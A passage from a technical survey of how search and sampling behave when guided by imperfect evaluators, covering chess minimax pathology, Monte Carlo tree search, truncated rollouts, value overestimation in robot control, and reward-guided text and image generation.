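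For tree search, the newer results do not point to any single threshold. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested two small base models with the same process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. On the MATH problems, tree search solved 71% and best-of-n 61% with a Qwen model, but with a Llama model tree search solved 57% and best-of-n 62%. Both methods did much better than a single unguided answer, which was right 46% of the time with Qwen and 38% with Llama. Majority voting was harder to beat. On easy questions, where most samples are right, best-of-n did worse than majority voting because it can pick a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, even if that answer appears only once. The highest-scoring wrong answers usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples.

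Two studies from the second half of 2026 are more favourable to guidance during the search. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language-model judge chose each of an agent's actions from up to nine candidates. The success rate rose steadily with the number of candidates, from 48.7% to 55.7% on one benchmark of agent tasks and from 49.8% to 54.3% on another. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) replaced a specialised process reward model with the base model's own judgements. Every method became much less accurate, but a tree search of limited width still had the best average and came first on three of four tasks. In the 2024 simulation, by contrast, a weaker judge moved tree search from first place to last. The backtracking study compared only two judges, so it can't show at what accuracy that reversal would happen, if it happens at all.

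The kind of error can matter more than its rate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) added several kinds of error to an exact checker, as Chen and colleagues had done, but used the checker to train a model instead of to select answers. Errors that left the ranking of answers intact did no harm. Random errors in 5% of the features the checker examined left the true reward at 0.82, close to the result with the exact checker, and errors in 30% lowered it to 0.64. With errors in 15% of the features, the true reward was 0.68 when the training method limited the size of each update and 0.08 when it did not.

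## Looking ahead a limited distance in games and simulated control

The checkers in the previous section judged finished answers. A chess program has to choose a move long before the game ends, because there are too many possible continuations for any computer to follow. It looks a few moves ahead and uses an *evaluation function*, a formula or neural network, to estimate which side is winning in the positions it reaches. This estimate is the proxy, and the true objective is the result of the game. Because the estimate is made before the outcome is known, it can have truncation bias. Looking further ahead should reduce that bias, and in chess it almost always leads to better moves, but in some other games it leads to worse ones.

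### Minimax and the horizon effect

*Minimax* works backwards from the estimates, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. A position where the program is to move gets the highest value among the positions that can follow, and a position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest. Suppose the program has two moves. After the first, the opponent can reach positions scored +5 or −2, and after the second, +1 or 0. The opponent would choose −2 after the first move and 0 after the second, so the program plays the second. This method finds the best move if the search reaches the end of the game, but a search that stops earlier still treats its estimates as exact.

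The positions where the search stops form its horizon. Suppose the program's bishop is trapped and the opponent will capture it next turn, a loss worth three pawns. A search of two plies (one move by each side) gives nearly every move a score of −3. But one move offers a pawn with check. The opponent has to answer the check and does so by taking the pawn, and the search stops there with a score of −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn, but the bishop is still trapped, and the total loss rises to four pawns. Hans Berliner, a chess champion and programmer, named this the *horizon effect* in 1973.

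A four-ply search would give the sacrifice its true score of −4 and reject it, but two such checks in a row would mislead that search too. The error differs from noise because it depends on the move being scored. Moves that delay a loss score better than moves that accept it.

Chess programs reduce the problem by searching beyond the limit while captures are available. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) describes a version in which the side to move can either capture something or accept the current count of pieces, and the search stops when that side has no captures. This prevents the search from stopping just after the program's queen has taken a defended pawn. It doesn't solve the bishop example, where the program is to move at the limit, because the search still stops at −1 if the program has no captures.

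### How deeper search can make the result worse

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found that deeper minimax search can be less reliable even when the evaluation function makes only random errors. Researchers call this *game-tree pathology*.

Suppose every position is either a win or a loss for the program, and that the evaluation function scores each lost position as a win with probability 0.1, independently of the others, but never scores a win as a loss. If the program is to move and all b of its moves lose, the maximum is wrong when at least one of the resulting positions is scored as a win. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9ᵇ, which is 0.19 for two moves and 0.65 for ten.

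One level closer to the start of the search, the opponent chooses among b positions and minimax takes the minimum. If all b replies lead to lost positions of this kind, the minimum is wrong only if all of them look like wins. This happens with probability 0.036 for b = 2 and 0.014 for b = 10, so the minimising level removes most of the error. But if only one reply defeats the program, the minimum is wrong whenever that reply looks harmless, so the minimising level does not reduce the error.

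The average therefore depends on how often the opponent has only one good reply. In Beal's 1980 model, wins and losses are assigned at random, and a share k of positions is lost for the side to move. This share stays the same at every depth only if (1 − k)ᵇ = k, where b is the number of moves per position. With ten moves per position, k is 0.165, and 39% of won positions have exactly one winning move. The last column of the table averages over all positions that are truly lost for the program with the opponent to move.

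| Moves per position | Evaluated directly | After the maximum, all moves lost | After the minimum, all replies defeat the program | After the minimum, one reply does | After the minimum, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.014 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

With ten moves per position, a two-ply search misjudges such a position almost five times as often as the evaluation function alone. Beal derived a general rule for small errors in both directions, in which each extra ply multiplies the error rate by

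bk/(1 − k).

This factor is 1.24 for two legal moves per position, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty, which is roughly the number in a typical chess position.

Searching deeper increases the error at some positions and reduces it at others. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, consider two moves per position and an evaluation that can mistake a win for a loss or a loss for a win. With an error rate of 0.1, one extra ply lowers the error to 0.01 if both moves win and to 0.09 if one does, but raises it to 0.19 if both lose. They conclude that any game that either side can win should contain some positions where searching deeper hurts. Their modified minimax tracks the likely error along with each value and stops early where going deeper would increase that error.

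### A game with worse moves at greater depth

A program can still choose the right move when its values are wrong, as long as it ranks its moves correctly. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, therefore measured the moves themselves. He used a game invented by Judea Pearl, played on a board of random 1s and 0s. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. The last player to move wins if that square contains a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board, which is sensible because that player is more likely to win when there are more of them.

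Nau also simulated a related game in which each move changes the strength of a position by only one point, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. The table shows how often the program chose correctly ten moves from the end, when one of its two moves won and the other lost.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 90.1% |
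| 4 | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 96.2% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.4% |
| 9 or 10 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, searching deeper made the choice slightly worse, then much worse at depth 8, until the search could determine the outcome exactly. Even at depth 8, the program did better than choosing at random.

This happened even though the evaluation function became more accurate towards the end of the game. With a search of depth 1, the program chose wrongly 41% of the time fifteen moves from the end, but only 5% of the time three moves from the end. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) reports that Pearl showed in 1983 that accuracy must improve by more than 50% per level to prevent pathology. In Nau's game, the share of wrong choices fell by only about 16% per level.

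Pearl suggested that ordinary games meet this requirement because many lines of play end early, as in a quick checkmate, in positions that the program can score exactly. He called these positions traps. Abramson tested the idea by changing the evaluation function so that it recognised some certain wins and losses in the middle of Pearl's game, such as a complete row of 1s. The new function produced no pathology in any of the settings where counting 1s had.

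### What decides whether depth helps

Simulations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) and earlier work suggest that three main factors affect whether looking ahead helps. The first is the number of moves per position. With more moves, minimax takes the maximum or minimum of more estimates, so a single bad estimate is more likely to decide the result.

Searching deeper can reduce error when nearby positions have similar outcomes. In the worked example, if all of the opponent's replies lose whenever one does, the minimising level removes almost all of the error. Beal added this similarity to the 1980 model by giving a fraction of positions continuations that were all won or all lost. With sixteen moves per position, searching deeper began to help once that fraction passed about 0.3. In real king-and-pawn against king endgames, he found fractions of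 0.7 to 0.8.

The third factor is how finely the evaluation function distinguishes positions. A function with only a few possible values tends to give every move the same score after a deep search, so the program has to choose at random. Early studies found that finer scores did not eliminate pathology. Later studies found that finer scores helped, and that games with more moves per position needed finer scores. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) argue in *Why Minimax Works* that, even in games without special structure, pathology disappears if errors are less likely in deeper searches.

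Chess mostly avoids this problem because a single move usually changes little, evaluation functions give finely graded scores, and many lines contain early wins or losses. Errors also do less harm when nearby positions share them. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of king and rook against king endgames in which deeper search made the values less accurate but the moves better. The evaluation function had a similar bias for all the positions being compared, which left their order unchanged.

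Pathology still occurs in some games and puzzles. Zuckerman and colleagues report that, in the 2010 experiments, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames were pathological. The African board game kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. In the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent, 19.7% of positions were pathological. Luštrek and Bulitko study the same problem in map route-finding in *Thinking Too Much*.

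### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which adds one position at a time to the tree and spends more effort on promising moves. In UCT, the most common version, the search follows the move with the highest value of

average score + c × √(log N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the current position and n the number of visits to the position after the move. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight. The score of each new position then enters the averages of all the positions on the path to it.

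Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024; first released in 2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Monte-Carlo tree search can also get worse with more search. In their artificial games, a player in a won position always has one move that keeps the win, and every other move loses it with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. They generated 500 games for each setting, gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 search steps, and drew its evaluations from the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

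With γ = 1, more search led to worse choices for every number of moves per position and every value of c tested. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and c was large. With γ = 0.5, it almost never happened.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that, with γ = 1 and a large enough c, UCT gets worse even if it evaluates every position correctly. This happens because UCT averages its evaluations. Suppose each position has two moves. One level below the position reached by the correct move, all positions are wins, while only half are wins below the wrong move. Five levels below, the shares are 69% and 66%, and the difference keeps halving with every level. A large c makes the search explore all branches about equally, so the averages of the two moves become almost the same. Minimax with correct evaluations avoids this problem because it takes maxima and minima instead of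 averages.

With the Stockfish-like evaluations, however, minimax also got worse with depth in these games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more. A finely graded evaluation function is therefore not enough to prevent pathology. UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game, so it and minimax do not always fail in the same games.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chess. About 40% to 50% of the chess positions in the study had an estimated critical rate above 0.9. But later in the game most rates were close to 0 or 1, whereas the artificial games used one rate throughout. The study did not show UCT getting worse with more search in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise developers to measure performance at several search budgets before using the method in a new domain.

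### Truncated rollouts

A program can also evaluate a position by simulating what happens next. It follows a *base policy*, a fixed rule for choosing actions, and adds up the rewards or costs. In a *truncated rollout*, it stops after m steps and adds an estimate of the remaining rewards or costs.

Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP*, used this method for a simulated robot that repairs a damaged pipeline without knowing where all the damage is. The program first considers all actions over ℓ steps, then simulates the base policy for m steps, and finally adds the estimate Ĵ. The numbers are costs, so lower is better. Let J* be the lowest achievable cost, J_base the cost of always following the base policy, and J_new the cost of acting on the search. A cost one step later counts only α times as much, where α is less than 1. For any two of these functions,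 ‖A − B‖ is their largest difference over all states. Then

‖J_new − J*‖ ≤ 2α^ℓ/(1 − α) × ‖R_m − J*‖,

where R_m is the expected cost of m simulated steps plus the discounted estimate. In every state, it is also true that

J_new ≤ J_base + 2/(1 − α) × ‖Ĵ − J_base‖.

If the estimate is exactly right about the base policy, acting on the search is therefore never worse than following that policy. With a wrong estimate it can be worse. The inequality doesn't contain m, but simulation reduces the effect of the estimate's error by a factor of α^m, and the lookahead reduces it by a further α^ℓ. The possible extra cost compared with the base policy is therefore at most

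2α^(ℓ+m)/(1 − α) × ‖Ĵ − J_base‖.

Suppose α = 0.95, ℓ = 1, and the estimate is wrong by at most 1. The worst-case limit on the extra cost is 38 with no rollout, 23 with ten steps, 2.9 with fifty and 0.2 with a hundred, though the actual loss may be much smaller. Reducing m saves computation and avoids the random variation of long simulations, but makes the decision depend more on the estimate.

A longer rollout isn't always more accurate, because it measures the cost of the base policy instead of the best policy. If the cost estimate is within 2 of the lowest achievable cost J* in every state, but the base policy costs up to 10 more than necessary, the error ‖R_m − J*‖ is at most 2 with no rollout and approaches 10 as the rollout length m grows. Bhattacharya and colleagues say that developers typically choose m and the lookahead length ℓ by trial and error.

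### When a search exploits a learned value function

These bounds depend on the largest error in any state, and a search that compares many possible futures is likely to find states where the error is large. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated robots in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that search can do harm even when the program's model of the world is accurate, whereas the usual explanation for poor results is that errors in the model build up with each predicted step.

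Chang and colleagues added the search procedure from TD-MPC2 to MR.Q, a learning method that normally acts without search. MR.Q trains a policy to choose actions and a *value function* to estimate the total future reward of an action. It also learns to predict what happens next, but uses these predictions only to help train the rest of the system. At every step, the added search scores 512 sequences of three actions by their predicted rewards plus the value function's estimate at the end. It then generates new sequences based on the best 64, repeats this for six rounds, carries out one action and starts again.

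The table shows average scores after a million training steps. Scores on the five Gym tasks, such as making a simulated animal run, are scaled so that random actions score 0 and an older learning method scores 1. The other columns show average total reward divided by 1,000, for 28 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) and for a humanoid robot with and without controllable hands. MRS.Q is the repaired version.

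| Method | Gym | DMC | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding search cut the Gym score by more than half. On Walker2d, where a two-legged robot has to walk, the score fell from 6,039 to 169, and on HalfCheetah it fell from 12,939 to 4,544. However, search helped the humanoid with hands.

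Model accuracy did not explain the difference. On a humanoid running task, MR.Q predicted both the next state and the value of a sequence more accurately than TD-MPC2, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 96 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 67.

The problem was the value function, whose training assumes that the learned policy will choose the next action. When search is used, it chooses the robot's actions instead, so the value function has to estimate the results of policy actions that the robot has not tried in those situations. If an estimate is too high, no experience corrects it, and the search favours sequences that end with such estimates. This is the winner's curse again, but here the chosen actions also become the training data. Chang and colleagues compared the estimates with the rewards the robots received and found that adding search had caused overestimation in almost every task.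 Of the tasks they compared, search improved MR.Q only on Ant, which had the least overestimation.

MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in training and when it scores sequences. This can reduce how much the search overrates the sequence it picks. Suppose 1,000 sequences are equally good, and each value function adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. The best-looking sequence is typically overrated by about 3.2 with one value function, by 1.9 with the lower of two estimates, and by close to 0 with the lowest of ten. With the lowest of twenty, it is typically underrated by 0.5. Errors that all the value functions share would remain.

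Using two value functions in MRS.Q instead of ten lowered the Gym score by 0.63 and the score for the humanoid with hands by 0.40. Using twenty made little difference. This is good evidence that overestimation caused much of the harm, because the search procedure stayed the same. The comparison doesn't show how much search itself contributed to the gain over the original MR.Q, because MRS.Q also added more value functions and made some smaller changes.

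The repair worked less well on DMC, where MRS.Q still scored slightly below MR.Q, which doesn't search. BMPC, which instead trains the policy to imitate the search, scored 0.86 on DMC but only 0.54 on Gym. Search also lengthened training. On HalfCheetah, training took 53 hours with MRS.Q and 10 with MR.Q.

Even with a perfect model and value function, search can fail because it tries too few sequences. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves forward and the other nine lead to a permanent dead end. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a good one if the sequences are three steps long, but only one chance in ten million if they are ten steps long. A program that took the action with the highest value at each step would succeed every time.

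## Scoring half-finished text and images

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and an image generator turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps. A program can steer either process before it finishes. ARGS, described earlier, does this for text. Like a chess program at its search horizon, it has to score something whose outcome is still undecided, but it uses a reward model trained only on finished answers.

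### What the beginning of an answer is worth

Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe with wine, and a search is choosing between two partial answers, or prefixes, "Yes, that's fine." and "That depends on which". A reward model might give the first 0.5, because it looks like a complete though careless answer, and the second −1, because it looks like an unfinished sentence. If the base model's completions of the first average −0.5 and those of the second average 2, a search that trusts the prefix scores will favor the worse prefix.

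Training on complete answers does not prevent this. The Bradley–Terry method fits the scores to people's choices between complete answers and does not constrain the scores of prefixes. The scores from two reward models could match for every complete answer and differ for every prefix. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such prefix scores as arbitrary.

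The usual remedy is to score a prefix by its expected final reward,

v(prefix) = E[r | prefix],

where the average runs over the completions that the base model would write. If answers are simply right or wrong, v is the chance that the base model gets from this prefix to a right answer.

The KL-penalised policy described earlier weights each complete answer by w = exp(r/λ). Redefining v(prefix) as E[w | prefix] makes it possible to sample from this policy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a method that multiplies the base model's probability of each next token by v(new prefix)/v(old prefix). The results are valid probabilities because v(old prefix) is the average of v(new prefix) over the possible next tokens. Over a whole answer, each intermediate v appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the ratios multiply to w divided by a constant.

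### The average completion or the best one

Rashid and colleagues object to scoring a prefix by the average reward of its completions. In their example, one prefix leads equally often to answers with rewards of 6 and −6, while another always leads to a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so averaging ranks the second prefix higher even though only the first can lead to the best answer. They propose scoring a prefix by its best possible completion.

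The reward model FaRMA learns to score unfinished answers in two alternating stages. One fits the scores of complete answers to human preferences, as usual. The other moves the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. If the two are equal for every prefix, each prefix has the score of its best completion. FaRMA also scores every possible next token in a single call, whereas earlier methods made a separate call for each candidate.

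Whether to score a prefix by its average completion or its best one depends on what chooses the remaining tokens. If the base model chooses them alone, the two prefixes are worth 0 and 4. If an accurate guide chooses them, the first prefix is worth 6. If the guide is inaccurate, taking the highest of thousands of token scores introduces the winner's curse at every training step.

The table shows average rewards for summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue. PARGS is an earlier method that trains on the beginnings of preferred and rejected answers, assuming that the better answer also has the better beginning. It can therefore give the wrong score to a good beginning that appears in the data mostly with bad endings.

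| Method | What the prefix score estimates | Summaries | Dialogue | Minutes for the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | Nothing definite (full-answer model) | 1.46 | 1.41 | 32 |
| Controlled decoding | Average completion | 1.15 | 1.24 | 29 |
| PARGS | How often answers with this beginning win | 1.56 | 1.63 | 31 |
| FaRMA | Best completion | 2.05 | 1.80 | 5 |

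FaRMA scored highest on both tasks, although PARGS scored slightly higher on a third dataset. With only 50 to 100 prompts per task, the standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so the summarisation result is much more certain than the dialogue one. ARGS scored higher than controlled decoding despite its arbitrary prefix scores, which fits the theory poorly. That gap could be due to chance, and the grader was also a full-answer reward model, which may favour a method that steers with one.

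### Stopping the continuation early

No program can list all the completions of a prefix, so it has to estimate v. It can sample M continuations and average their rewards, but running each one to the end is slow. Many methods stop after H further steps and score whatever is there. Let v_H be the average that infinitely many of these shortened continuations would give, and v̂ the average of the M actually drawn. Then

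v̂ − v = (v̂ − v_H) + (v_H − v).

The first bracket is sampling error, which is noise that averaging reduces. The second is truncation error, a bias that shrinks only if a longer horizon gives a better forecast.

Drawing more samples can make the choice worse. Suppose prefix A has a true value of 0.7 but its continuations score 0.5 on average after H steps, while prefix B has a true value and an average score of 0.6. If the scores of single continuations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, a program that averages four per prefix wrongly picks B 68% of the time, and one that averages a hundred picks B 99% of the time.

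Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CANVAS*, where a language model writes drawings as code, one stroke at a time. Their program samples continuations of each candidate stroke, renders them and has another model score how well each picture fits the request. It credits each stroke with the change in that score. Over a complete drawing, the changes add up to the final score, so extra strokes earn no credit in themselves. But if a continuation stops after H strokes, the changes add up to the score of an unfinished drawing, which the program treats as finished.

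Wu and colleagues compared horizons of one, two and three strokes with continuations that ran to the end, using twelve measures of quality. The one-stroke horizon was best on six measures and took about 18 seconds per drawing, while running to the end was best on only one and took about 228 seconds. Removing the truncation error therefore did not produce the best drawings, which may be due to sampling error, because the method weights each continuation by its probability and the probabilities of long continuations differ enormously. But the scores show no clear trend as the horizon grows. On a measure of structural coherence, they were 0.93, 0.57 and 0.70 for one, two and three strokes and 0.65 for full continuations, so the results are of little help in choosing H for other tasks.

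### What to give a trajectory that was cut off

Some training methods also stop attempts early and must still assign them a reward. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, language models that consult a search engine before answering. Their method grows a tree of partial attempts, or trajectories, and spends more computation on the promising branches, while other branches end without an answer.

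The researchers estimated the value of such a branch with an answer score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the correct answer after the searches made so far. They compared five rewards for cut-off trajectories on a 3-billion-parameter model and seven sets of questions. Two of the rewards changed after 150 of the 200 training rounds.

| Reward for a cut-off trajectory | Average accuracy |
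|---|---|
| Zero | 36.9% |
| Answer score | 37.9% |
| Half the answer score | 38.4% |
| Half the answer score, later 1 if the score is at least 0.5 and otherwise 0 | 39.2% |
| Half the answer score, later the full score | 39.9% |

Giving unfinished searches zero reward did worst. An unfinished search with a good chance of success then gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so training discourages both equally. Giving full credit from the start also did worse than giving half credit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that full credit rewards incomplete work too generously early in training.

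The spread is only three percentage points. Computing the answer score also requires the correct answer, so an agent cannot use it to steer a search on a new question. Average accuracy was 35.5% when the program ignored the score in choosing which branches to extend, and 39.9% when it gave the score a moderate weight. A weight five times as large did worse on most of the question sets, even though the score relies on the correct answer.

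### Exact scores and the wrong search

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* reports that beam search can fail even if every prefix is scored with its exact expected reward, and that methods designed to maximise reward sometimes get less of it than methods designed to sample.

In an invented example, every completion of opening A has quality 0.4. Of the base model's completions of opening B, 30% have quality 1 and the rest have quality 0, depending on the next token. The exact averages are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. Greedy search, which always takes the highest score, therefore chooses A and ends with 0.4, although B followed by the right token would give 1.

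Suppose the program samples instead, choosing each token with probability proportional to its base probability times v. If the base model gives the two openings equal probability, the program chooses B 43% of the time. After B, it always reaches the perfect answer because the other branch has a value of zero. The average quality of the program's answers is 0.66.

A beam search that keeps two prefixes would also find the perfect answer here. But if there are four equally likely openings like A and one like B, a beam of four drops B and ends with 0.4, while sampling averages 0.49. This failure comes from always taking the maximum of scores that average over completions. The best-completion score of Rashid and colleagues would give B a value of 1, so greedy search would succeed.

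### How small errors compound

Sampling is exact when the scores are exact, but it has its own weakness when they are slightly wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* demonstrates this with a base model that writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random. A string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. After h of H letters, a prefix without a c has the exact value (2/3)^(H−h).

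Suppose the learned score is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*. The program should choose *a* and *b* equally often, but it chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. These errors multiply along the string. A string of 60 *a*'s and 40 *b*'s becomes about 6.7 (1.1²⁰) times as likely as one with 40 *a*'s and 60 *b*'s, though the two should be equally likely.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. The distance between the distribution of the strings produced and the right distribution is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Every string produced still earns the full reward, but the strings appear in the wrong proportions.

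In a second example from the paper, the base model writes random 0s and 1s, while in the target distribution 73% of the digits are 1s. The learned score is exact but one step late, so each prefix gets the value of the prefix without its latest digit. Both candidates for the next digit therefore receive the same score, and the program still writes half 0s and half 1s, as it would without guidance.

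The final error does not grow with length if the score of every prefix equals the average score of its extensions. The learned scores are then exactly right for some slightly different reward. Ordinary training does not enforce this equality.

### Random backtracking

The delayed score does contain useful information, but it arrives one step after the choice. A program that can delete a token can still use it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* builds a sampler, VGB, on this idea. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it either deletes the latest token or adds a new one, at random, with these weights:

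- deleting the latest token: v̂(current prefix)
- adding a particular token: the base model's probability of that token × v̂(new prefix)

With the delayed score, VGB's next move after writing a 0 deletes that 0 with probability 65%. For a 1, the probability is 41%, so 1s survive more often.

The weights also explain why errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes do not change the relative shares of complete answers in the long run. The sampler is a random walk on a tree of prefixes. Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the base model's probability of that prefix leaves the move probabilities unchanged, and it gives the link between a prefix and its extension the same weight in both directions. That weight is the base probability of the extension times its v̂. In the long run, the walk visits each point on the tree in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has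 only one link, whose weight is its base probability times its final score, so the scores of unfinished prefixes affect how much time the walk spends among those prefixes but not how often it visits one complete answer relative to another.

This argument assumes that the final score is correct. If the score comes from a flawed reward model, VGB samples faithfully from the wrong target. Backtracking then corrects errors in scoring unfinished outputs, but not any over-optimisation of the finished answer.

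VGB also takes many steps. If every v̂ is within a constant factor of v, a walk needs roughly H² steps, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to its long-run distribution. The walk may then end at an unfinished prefix, and repeating it until it ends on a complete answer brings the total to about H³ steps. A modified walk reduces this to H². Drawing complete answers and rejecting most of them requires no intermediate scores, but the number of attempts can grow exponentially with H. If the scores are accurate only on average, VGB has a weaker guarantee, which is that most answers typical of the target keep a reasonable chance of appearing.

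The experiments used small models and short outputs. On the a, b and c task with a learned score, VGB stayed closer to the target than plain guided sampling, and its advantage grew with length. When a half-billion-parameter language model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70, with standard errors of 7 and 8, but did about as well as the baseline on the types of object and the number of distinct cases. GPT-4o-mini also rated VGB's sentences without the letter e as more coherent. In these runs the walk stopped at the first complete answer, which saves time but is not the procedure the theorems cover.

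### Keeping many partial answers

*Sequential Monte Carlo* limits the effect of scoring errors by working on many answers at once. It extends each of N partial answers by one step and divides the answer's new score by its old one. It then samples N of the extended answers with replacement, with probabilities proportional to these ratios. Answers with high ratios tend to be copied, and those with low ratios tend to disappear. Unlike beam search, it gives even a low-scoring answer some chance of survival.

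Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, bound the cost of this method by the one-step error of the scores, also called the Bellman error. It is ε if the score of every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score of its extensions. The final scores are again exact. For answers of T steps, Zhu and Lu prove that in the worst case any method needs time at least proportional to (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to come reasonably close to the target. They also prove that sequential Monte Carlo comes within a total variation distance δ of it if

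N ≥ L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ),

where L is the largest factor by which the score can change in one step. The table gives the terms that contain ε for answers of 100 steps.

| One-step error ε | Lower bound for any method | Particles sufficient for sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 575 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1% | 1.9 | 369 |
| 0.1% | 1.07 | 1.8 |

The two bounds are far apart at 10%, but both stay small once ε is well below 1/T. If ε shrinks like 1/T, the cost grows only polynomially with length. Zhu and Lu compare three methods in that range. The third generates complete guided answers one after another and accepts or rejects each by a rule that corrects the bias of the guidance. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the bounds on running time are:

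| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo | L⁶T²/δ |
| Random backtracking (VGB) | LT³ × log(1/δ) |
| Guided answers with accept-or-reject correction | LT³ × log(1/δ) |

Sequential Monte Carlo scales better with length but worse with accuracy, since halving δ doubles the computation it needs. If we also ignore logarithmic factors, its bound is lower only when T exceeds L⁵/δ, which is 320 steps for L = 2 and δ = 0.1. These bounds describe the worst case, so measured running times could rank the methods differently.

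The guarantee for VGB, the backtracking method, also covers some scores for which the particle bound is useless. For example, the delayed score is always within a factor of two of the truth, which is accurate enough for VGB's guarantee, but its one-step error of 86% is too large for the particle bound to be useful.

For plain guided sampling, with one answer and no correction, Zhu and Lu prove that the distance from the target is at most 2Tε. This doesn't support their conclusion that such guidance is useful only if ε is below 1/(2T), because the actual distance can be well below the upper limit. In the a, b and c example, overrating a by 1% gives a one-step error of about 0.5%. For 100 letters the limit is then 2 × 100 × 0.005 = 1, which rules nothing out, but the actual distance is about 0.02.

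### Why image guidance overshoots

An image generator of the diffusion or flow type starts from noise and adjusts the whole picture a little at each step. To guide it towards a high reward r, the program needs the same kind of quantity as for text,

v(x) = E[exp(g × r) | x],

where x is the unfinished image, the average runs over the finished images it could become, and g sets the strength of the guidance. At each step the program nudges x in the direction that raises log v. With the exact v, the finished images follow the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(g × r), which is the intended target.

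In practice, programs estimate the average from a few sampled finished images, often just one. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this alone causes over-optimisation, even if the reward is exactly right. The random part of the sampling error averages out over many small steps, but a bias remains, because the logarithm of an average over a few samples is not, on average, the logarithm of the true average. With one sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the program simply moves toward higher expected reward.

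Their Gaussian example makes the bias explicit. Represent an image by a single number and let the reward be −(image − a)², so that a is the ideal. Suppose the finished images that could come from x have mean m and variance s². Apart from a factor common to both, the push towards a is

- exact guidance: 2g(a − m)/(1 + 2gs²)
- one sample: 2g(a − m).

The one-sample push is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2gs². The excess is largest early on, when much of the picture is still undecided and s² is therefore large. If the base model's images have mean μ and variance σ², these are the final results.

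| gσ² | Distance from μ to a covered, exact | With one sample | Variance left, exact | With one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 42% | 67% | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 89% | 121% | 11% | 0.03% |

Once gσ² reaches about 0.85, the average image goes past the ideal, and the variety among images collapses. The stronger push does not always increase the reward. At gσ² = 2, one-sample guidance gets a lower reward than exact guidance if μ is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from a.

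The benefit of drawing more samples grows very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that drawing k samples can move the result at most a constant times √(log k) away from the one-sample result. Doubling that limit would mean going, for example, from 8 samples to 4,096 at every step.

They propose reducing the guidance strength early on instead. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, the damped strength is

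g_t = g/(1 + 2g·s_t²), with s_t² = σ²(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²σ²).

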